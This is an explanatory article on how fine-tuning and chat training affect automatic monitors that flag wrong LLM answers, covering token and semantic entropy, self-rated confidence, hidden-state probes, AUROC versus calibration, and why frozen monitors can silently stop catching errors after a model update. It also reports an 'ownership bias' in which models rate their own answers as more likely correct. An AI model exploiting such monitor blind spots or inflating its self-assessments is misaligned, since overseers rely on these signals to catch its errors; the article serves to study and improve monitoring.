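# Does domain fine-tuning make a model's mistakes easier or harder to detect?

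## How a model's errors are detected, and what fine-tuning can change

Large language models generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and some of that text is wrong yet reads as smoothly as the rest. Nobody can check all of it by hand, so developers use error monitors, which are automatic scores used to flag outputs that are probably wrong. Many monitors compute the score from the model itself, for example from the probabilities it assigns to each word. These monitors need no search engine or human reader, but they are tied to one version of the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, produces a new version. Its errors may be fewer or of a different kind, and the signals that revealed errors in the old version may have changed.

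### Inside the model, and how developers train it

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the network picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The software can always pick the most likely token, or it can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it picks at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

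The network computes those probabilities through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The network converts only the last layer's hidden state directly into probabilities. The earlier hidden states hold intermediate results, which can include information that never appears in the text.

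A base model has been trained only to predict text, and any later training is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and the intermediate versions along with the final models. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. When the examples cover many kinds of request, developers call this instruction tuning, and it turns a base model into an assistant.

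The next stage is preference training, in which the model learns from several answers to the same prompt and a record of which ones people or another model preferred. In one well-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, needs no separate model to predict preferences and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that come largely from checks a program can run, such as testing whether code works.

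Post-training is small next to the training of the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million supervised fine-tuning examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons at length. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days training the base model and nine days on post-training.

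The order of the stages varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. It includes Apertus, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and an Olmo 3 variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Even a base model may have seen many requests with their answers. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the late base-training data.

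Domain fine-tuning usually starts after these stages, when a hospital or software firm, for example, trains a finished assistant further on material from one field or task, such as medical questions or calls to software tools. Many use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and trains only small matrices added to them. The network computes with the sum of the two, so hidden states and probabilities change under LoRA as they do under full fine-tuning.

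### Four families of monitor

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts monitors into four groups by the signal they use: token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, the model's assessment of its own answer, or its internal states. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) describes another survey with nearly the same four groups.

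**Token probabilities.** Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at one position. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, then

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log p_i(v).$$

When two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). When one has 0.97 and the other 0.03, it is 0.13. A monitor can average this over the answer or take the highest value. It can also ignore the alternatives and use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$, the log of the sequence probability is

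$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x),$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$. This penalises length. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.35 and a forty-token answer only 0.015, although neither contains a weak spot. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging:

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)\right).$$

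Both answers now score 1.11. A higher score means the model assigned its own text a lower probability, and a monitor treats the answer as more suspect.

**Agreement between answers.** Token probabilities mix up doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that is equally likely to write "Paris" and "It's Paris" has high entropy and no uncertainty about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get round this by working with meanings. They sample several answers to one question, usually ten, and use a second language model to judge whether any two of them imply each other. Answers that do go into the same cluster. In the simpler, "discrete" version, $K$ answers fall into $M$ clusters $C_1, \ldots, C_M$ and the semantic entropy is

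$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|C_k|}{K}\,\log\frac{|C_k|}{K}.$$

Discrete semantic entropy is 0 when ten answers share one meaning and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. A split of seven, two and one gives 0.80. The full version weights each answer by its sequence probability, but in the paper's tests the two versions performed about equally well. The discrete version uses only the text of the answers, so it also works on models whose internals are closed.

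The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. If a model repeats the same misconception ten times, its semantic entropy is zero and the monitor does not flag the error.

**Self-assessment.** A developer can also prompt the model to rate its own answer. One method is to ask for a stated confidence between 0 and 100. In another, called P(True), the developer gives the model its answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Both methods are easy to set up, but Kang and colleagues caution that the rating can inherit the biases of the model that produced the answer.

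**Internal states.** The last family reads the hidden states, usually with a linear probe. The developer collects a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's answers, marks each as right or wrong, and stores the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ from one layer at one token. Logistic regression then finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ for which

$$s = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

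comes as close as possible to 1 on wrong answers and to 0 on right ones. The language model itself does not change. Geometrically, $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and an answer looks more suspect the further its hidden state lies along that direction.

### Ranking right and wrong answers

The most common measure of a monitor's performance is AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Kang and colleagues used AUROC to compare methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and generated biographies (FactScore-Bio).

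| Family | Method | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Sequence probability with extra weight on the tokens that carry the answer (MARS) | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 |
| Agreement | Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Self-assessment | Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |
| Internal states | Classifier on one layer (SAPLMA) | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |

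The classifier on hidden states is clearly the best detector on short answers, partly because it is the only one of the four trained on labelled answers, but it is the worst on biographies. Even before fine-tuning, no family of detection methods is best on every task.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that hidden states carry information about errors. They trained linear probes on four models and ten datasets and found that performance depended heavily on which token the probe used. On trivia questions with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last token of the output scored 0.71, while a probe on the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, scored 0.85. The best measure based on the output alone scored 0.75. Probes trained on one task and tested on another rarely beat that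 measure unless the two tasks called for similar skills.

Later work has mostly confirmed both findings. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of signal on seven datasets and found that plain linear probes on hidden states and attention patterns were hard to beat on the kind of question they were trained on. About 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for most of the benefit. On other kinds of question, the probes performed worse and lost much of their advantage over simpler signals. A probe can therefore fail because the questions changed, even when the model stayed the same, so a study of fine-tuning has to keep the questions fixed to rule this out.

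### Calibration, and why it is a different matter

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their size. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it by example: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out right. To put a number on the departures, they sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

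$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. An ECE of 0 is ideal. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, call it the most widely used measure of its kind, but they add that nobody can estimate it with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data, and that the usual binned versions are only approximations. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore deserve little weight.

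A hypothetical example shows that a model can have a perfect ECE while its AUROC is well below 1. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6. It gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right, so confidence equals accuracy in both groups and ECE is 0. In total, 150 answers are right and 50 are wrong. A random right answer has confidence 0.9 with probability 90/150 = 0.6, and a random wrong answer has confidence 0.6 with probability 40/50 = 0.8. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. The two tie another 44% of the time, and ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

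Now suppose fine-tuning changes none of the answers and only raises the confidence, to 0.99 in the first group and 0.95 in the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence where 90 of 100 answers are right | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Confidence where 60 of 100 answers are right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Errors caught by flagging confidence below 0.8 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

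The gaps between confidence and accuracy are now 0.09 and 0.35, which average 0.22. The order of the answers has not changed, so AUROC hasn't either. But a monitor that flags every answer with confidence below 0.8 used to catch 40 of the 50 errors, with 60 false alarms, and now catches none. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by raising the cutoff to 0.97, which flags the same 100 answers as before.

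*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) makes this argument about probes that flag harmful prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an update that shifts every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged but can still move cases across the old cutoff. Researchers generally prefer threshold-free measures because they make methods easier to compare, but a deployed monitor always has a threshold, so these measures can miss the problem.

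Calibration can also improve without better ranking. Any rescaling that keeps the order can have this effect, including temperature scaling, the one-number correction that Guo and colleagues recommend. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows this with real data, using a two-number rescaling fitted to each model's reported probabilities. For the four models used without further training, calibration error fell by a factor of between 5.1 and 10.9, while AUROC changed by at most 0.003 for any model. At the extreme, a model that gave all 200 answers in the example a confidence of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.5.

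The same caution applies to probe outputs, which lie between 0 and 1 but can't be read as probabilities until someone calibrates them on separate data. Uncalibrated outputs are still good for ranking. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) omits calibration error for its own probes because their training gives extra weight to the rarer class, which shifts the scale of the output.

### Three questions about a fine-tuned model

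When an error monitor does worse after fine-tuning, studies often conflate three questions: whether the model's errors are more or less common than before, whether any signal from the model still separates right answers from wrong ones, and whether the existing monitor, with its old weights and threshold, still separates them.

Accuracy determines how common errors are, and it can improve while AUROC falls. If fine-tuning corrected 30 of the 40 errors in the unsure group of the original 200 answers without changing any confidence, errors would drop from 50 to 20, with ten in each group. AUROC would drop from 0.70 to 0.50, because confidence would no longer help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Yet the monitor with its cutoff at 0.8 would miss the same ten errors as before, and none of them would be harder to detect. Training would have removed errors that were easy to catch, and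 so changed the error mix, the shares of different kinds of error among all the model's errors. A paper that reported only the AUROC would make the fine-tuned model look worse.

Researchers have to measure a signal again on the fine-tuned model to find out whether it still distinguishes errors from correct answers. For entropy, perplexity or stated confidence, this means computing the AUROC of the new scores. To test whether the old monitor still works, they count the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises at its existing cutoff. If the monitor has no trained parts, only the cutoff can become outdated, but a probe's weights can too.

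Fine-tuning can affect frozen and refitted probes differently. Developers train a frozen probe before the update and apply it unchanged afterward, which is common practice according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). They train a refitted probe anew on the updated model's hidden states. For example, if hidden states had only two coordinates, horizontal and vertical, wrong answers might lie to the right in the original model, and the probe would learn to use the horizontal position. Fine-tuning might then move wrong answers to the top, so that the horizontal position no longer separated them from correct ones. The frozen probe would fall to chance, while a refitted probe would use the vertical position and do as well as the old probe did before the update.

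In that case the errors are as detectable as they were, and the monitor is out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) compares the original and refitted probes to distinguish a signal that training erased from one that only moved. If the refitted probe's performance falls too, a real loss is more likely but not certain. Another layer or token might still carry the information, or the error mix may have shifted towards mistakes that were always hard to catch. The size of the gap between the two probes also doesn't show how much of the change is movement and how much is loss, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out about its own measurements.

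A fine-tuned model gives different answers from the original, so someone has to mark the new answers as right or wrong before an error probe can be refitted. The refitted probe is then trained and tested on a different set of errors from the old one. The fairest design is to give both versions of the model the same questions and report accuracy together with the results of the frozen and refitted probes. A study needs the refitted probe to show that errors became harder to detect, and the frozen probe to show that a monitor already in use would have kept working.

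## Calibration before and after chat training

Researchers have studied chat training longer than any other model update. It turns a base model into a chat assistant through instruction tuning and, usually, preference training. Most of these studies measured calibration, so they are better evidence of whether a confidence cutoff chosen for the base model would still work than of whether wrong answers still get lower confidence than right ones.

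Base models can be expected to be well calibrated because developers train them to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "Paris" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.7. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on different text. Preference training uses other losses, which favour the preferred answer whether or not the model's probabilities match real frequencies.

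### The early findings

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. RLHF versions of the same models looked badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling largely repaired them. This method divides the scores $z_i$ that the network computes for each option by one number, the temperature $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

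$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability, at $T = 1$. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At $T = 2.5$, the value that Kadavath and colleagues used, two options at 0.95 and 0.05 move to 0.76 and 0.24. The same value worked on three different evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities by a constant factor. The authors called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could undo.

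Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options within a question, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. But an error monitor compares answers to different questions, and temperature scaling can change their order when there are more than two options per question. With two options, the order stays the same because the higher probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. For example, if the options in one question have probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and those in another have 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, the model is more confident in the first answer. At $T = 2.5$, the top probabilities become 0.39 and 0.45, so it is more confident in the second. This happens because a higher temperature raises every alternative relative to the top option, and the first question has three alternatives at 0.12 while the second has only one above 0.01.

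Temperature scaling can also change how longer answers rank by confidence, because each token has its own set of alternatives. The ranking can change too when the temperature varies between predictions, as in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024). In all these cases, a developer has to measure AUROC again after scaling.

GPT-4 is the best-known example of the damage. In 2023 OpenAI published two calibration plots for a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. Even after this tenfold rise, confidence and accuracy differed by only about seven percentage points on average. OpenAI did not report a ranking measure or whether temperature scaling would have closed the gap.

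Users of closed chat models often could not see token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) estimated them by sampling ten answers per question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. It compared this share with the confidence the model stated when asked for an answer and a probability together. It also measured how well each kind of confidence ranked the answers, using the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. This is roughly the model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. This AUC is different from AUROC, and it rises with overall accuracy. The results on trivia questions (TriviaQA) were as follows.

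| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | AUC, sampled | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for all five models, the result later papers usually cite, but it ranked answers better for only two of them. For Claude 1 and Llama 2, switching to stated confidence would have given a developer better calibrated scores but made errors harder to detect.

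A fitted temperature also helped less here than in Kadavath's test. For GPT-4 on science questions (SciQ), it lowered the ECE of the sampled shares only from 0.219 to 0.165. Sampling may be part of the reason, because when all ten answers agree, the estimated probability is 1, and temperature scaling leaves 1 unchanged. Tian and colleagues also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RLHF, using its actual log probabilities, and found that both ECE and AUC generally got worse.

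### Which stage does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained the base model LLaMA-7B in several ways and measured ECE after each pass through the data. The tasks were continuing ordinary text, completing the names of people and things in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE on all three, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. ECE rose most with Alpaca, a set of examples generated by an OpenAI model, and less with an equal number of examples written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that many Alpaca examples resemble one another.

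Calibration worsened with more passes over the fine-tuning data. After the first pass, the model trained on OpenAssistant data was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA itself, but the advantage disappeared in later passes. Calibration worsened less with LoRA, where further passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001. The decline looks like overfitting to a small dataset, which can happen even with a proper loss. Confidence after supervised fine-tuning also depends on label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to other tokens, and on how familiar the model already is with the facts in the examples.

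Zhu and colleagues then ran RLHF on the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further harm to calibration. This was a mild test because they used LoRA, took their preference data from GPT-4's rankings, and started from what was already their worst-calibrated model. Full-strength preference training on a well-calibrated model could behave differently, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports one case where it did. The paper follows Mistral-7B through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and checks whether the model's confidence in an answer's meaning, whatever the wording, matches its accuracy. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated.

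The two papers use different models, data and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration when developers train repeatedly on a small, uniform dataset, and that preference training can harm it even when the previous stage did not.

### Six models with and without chat training

In earlier comparisons, researchers usually tested base models on plain text and chat models in a chat format, so the format itself might have caused some of the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the format from that of chat training. They took six open models with published base and instruct versions and tested each instruct version twice on MMLU, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template,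 the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy (%): base | Instruct, plain | Instruct, chat | ECE: base | Instruct, plain | Instruct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
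| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 68.1 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The paper reports that instruction tuning changed accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and raised ECE by an average of 13.1 points. ECE roughly tripled. The chat template added 1.1 points of accuracy and another 2.74 points of ECE, so the training accounts for about five sixths of the total increase in ECE and the template for the rest.

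With the plain prompt, ECE rose by 0.02 for the larger Llama model but by 0.32 for the smaller Gemma, and in each family it rose more for the smaller model. In chat format, the smaller Gemma got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, about what it would have scored by giving every chosen answer a probability of 1. The paper describes an ECE that covers all four options, but that version could not go much above 0.2 at this accuracy, so the published values must cover only the chosen answer.

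Calibration clearly got worse in all six pairs, but we can't tell which training stage caused this because each developer's instruct version went through several. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not fit a temperature or report AUROC. They did report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which rose from 0.153 to 0.217 with the plain prompt. But that score combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell from the increase how much less effective, if at all, a monitor that ranks answers by probability became.

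Asking the models for their confidence did not remove the problem. Each model was given all four options in turn and asked how sure it was of each. Mean ECE rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.29 for the instruct models in chat format with P(True), and from 0.39 to 0.61 with stated percentages. The task differed from the one behind Tian's result, which these figures seem to reverse. Three of every four answers the models rated were wrong, which penalises any model that tends to agree with any answer it is given.

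The next experiment tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The question and answer stayed the same, but the answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. Average confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with verbal ratings such as "somewhat high". Only one of the four options could be right, but the confidence assigned to them, averaged across models, added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's.

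The same tendency appeared in school mathematics, in questions about common misconceptions, in open-ended MMLU questions, and in GPT-5.2, a closed model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it an ownership bias and contrast it with sycophancy, which would make models more confident in a user's answer. Developers can correct for it by putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. It is less clear whether it improves ranking, since an equal drop in confidence for right and wrong answers would not change AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear separation between right and wrong answers when they plotted confidence in the two positions against each other.

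### Why preference training might favour confident answers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) looked for a cause in the reward model, which predicts human preferences during RLHF. The researchers took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When the two answers were identical apart from the score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence one higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models rated the worse answer higher far more often than they did before the scores were added.

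If such a model sets the rewards, training should push stated confidence up regardless of accuracy. Leng and colleagues found this pattern in two published pairs of models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The models' stated confidence scores were spread across the scale before preference training and were mostly near the top afterwards. Unlike the sharpening that Kadavath and colleagues repaired, this can't be fixed by adjusting the temperature, because if a model gives nearly every answer a 9 or a 10, most right and wrong answers have tied scores, and no temperature can separate them. Leng and colleagues also report that both AUROC and calibration generally got worse under PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method in RLHF.

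The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores and the chat model's overconfidence are both better supported than the claim that one causes the other. In the ordinary PPO runs, no prompt included the added instruction to state a confidence score, so the bias had little chance to act directly. The overconfidence would have to spread from something more general, such as a preference for assertive language. The paper presents the bias only as a potential explanation.

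Their corrections provide some indirect support. One, PPO-M, first retrains the reward model to prefer high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. On GSM8K it lowered ECE for Llama 3 8B by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.73. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence adds to the reward of an answer that scores above average and takes away from one that scores below. Neither method needs labelled answers. Both therefore tie confidence to what the preference data or the reward model favour, which is only a stand-in for being correct.

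*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a broader explanation. Developers optimise for what benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

### Lower calibration error after post-training

By contrast, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy after reinforcement learning with rewards based on benchmark tasks. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

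The paper attributes the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy to higher accuracy. If a model's average confidence stays at 0.95 while training raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, the gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. AUROC stayed at around 0.81, so confidence separated the remaining errors from correct answers about as well as before.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, restored good calibration in a model whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. This result fits the argument about proper losses. But the fine-tuning data included examples of the model evaluating its own answers, so ordinary instruction tuning may not have the same effect.

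Another apparent exception comes from a different definition of calibration. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare how uncertain a model is about its own text with how well it predicts human text. For a model $\hat p$ and human text drawn from $p^*$, with $x$ as the prompt, the error is

$$\text{EntCE} = \Bigl|\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y \mid x)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y \mid x)\bigr]\;\Bigr|.$$

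When a base model starts generating text, the entropy of that text roughly equals the model's log loss on text that people wrote. As the generated text gets longer, small errors accumulate, entropy rises above log loss, and the writing becomes incoherent.

Instruction tuning lowers entropy, which brought it closer to log loss in most of the model families, though not in Llama 3. Tuning also raises log loss, and in the largest models entropy ended up too low. The calibration error, which is the gap between entropy and log loss, can therefore shrink while the model gets worse at predicting human text. For example, if tuning lowers a model's entropy from 3.0 to 2.4 per token and raises its log loss from 2.5 to 2.7, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the model goes from too uncertain to too certain.

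This improvement in entropy calibration is compatible with the worse calibration on MMLU. Chat training sharpens probabilities in both cases. Sharpening helps up to a point in long generated text, where the base model was too uncertain, but it makes the model overconfident on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's confidence was already about right. Measuring entropy calibration also doesn't involve marking answers right or wrong, so an improvement in it is not evidence that a monitor will catch more errors.

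### Using the base model to recalibrate

If the base model is well calibrated, developers can use its confidence as a reference for recalibrating the post-trained version, an idea behind *BaseCal* (2026). This doesn't require anyone to label answers as right or wrong. In a simple version, a developer runs both models on the same questions and fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence close to the base model's.

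Copying the base model's confidence to the post-trained model creates two problems. The models sometimes choose different answers, and the base model's confidence in its own answer is then weak evidence about whether the post-trained model's answer is correct. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, a 2025 method that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe, is designed for these cases. The post-trained model is also usually more accurate, so the copied confidence would be slightly too low. In the six pairs above, it would be about four points too low on average, far less than the overconfidence it replaced.

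A fitted temperature mainly changes the scale of the scores, so it can make an old cutoff usable again but adds no new information about which answers are wrong. Alternatively, a developer can score the post-trained model's answer by the probability the base model assigns to it. This separate signal might rank errors differently, but it requires running a second model. Both approaches require access to the base model, which companies that sell closed chat models often do not provide.

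## Preference training and repeated wrong answers

Chat training usually sharpens a model's probabilities, which harms calibration and makes the model more likely to give the same answer each time it is asked a question. Semantic entropy and other monitors based on repeated sampling treat agreement between answers as a sign that they are right, so they can detect a wrong answer only if the model's answers vary between runs.

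Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers Sydney four times, Melbourne three times, Canberra twice and Perth once. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.4\log 0.4 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 1.28,$$

more than half of the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, so a monitor with a reasonable cutoff flags the question. After further training, the model answers Sydney all ten times. One cluster now holds every sample, and the semantic entropy is $-1\log 1 = 0$. But a question that the model gets right ten times out of ten also scores 0, so no cutoff can separate the two.

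How much this hurts the monitor depends on whether the repeated answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers for which all samples have one meaning, $r$ the same share for right answers, and $A$ the AUROC among questions with more than one meaning. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-w)\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\,r + (1-w)(1-r)\,A.$$

The first term covers pairs in which the wrong answer varies and the right one repeats, which semantic entropy always ranks correctly. The second covers ties, and the third covers pairs in which both answers vary. Semantic entropy always misranks pairs in which the wrong answer repeats and the right one varies, so they add nothing to AUROC. AUROC therefore falls when training makes wrong answers vary less and rises when it makes right answers vary less. In at least one question-answering experiment, less varied output made errors easier to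 detect.

### How often models repeat themselves

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured repetition on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers of up to 40 tokens to each question and grouped them by overlap in wording. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. The share was 79% when Liu grouped the answers by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Liu calls this repetition "response homogenization."

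To test whether training was responsible, Liu compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on the first 200 questions. By the wording measure, the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% in the base version to 28.5% in the post-trained version, and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. The post-trained version had received both instruction tuning and preference training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

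Token entropy doesn't depend on answers differing from one another. On the single-group questions, it had an AUROC of 0.603, while semantic entropy had exactly 0.5. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, its AUROC reached 0.724. Liu concludes that preference training suppresses variation between answers much more than uncertainty within each answer.

The AUROC of 0.5 on single-group questions would be the same for any model, because these questions all have a semantic entropy of 0 and every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. The AUROC was 0.548 over all 790 questions and only 0.572 on those with more than one group. With 45.4% of answers marked wrong, the formula above implies that about 38% of wrong answers and 42% of right ones had a single group. Repetition was thus almost as common among wrong answers as among right ones, but semantic entropy was also weak at detecting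 errors where the answers varied.

The evidence for token entropy is modest too. An AUROC of 0.603 is not far above guessing, and on GSM8K, answer length alone scored 0.849. Adding entropy to length improved that by only 0.002.

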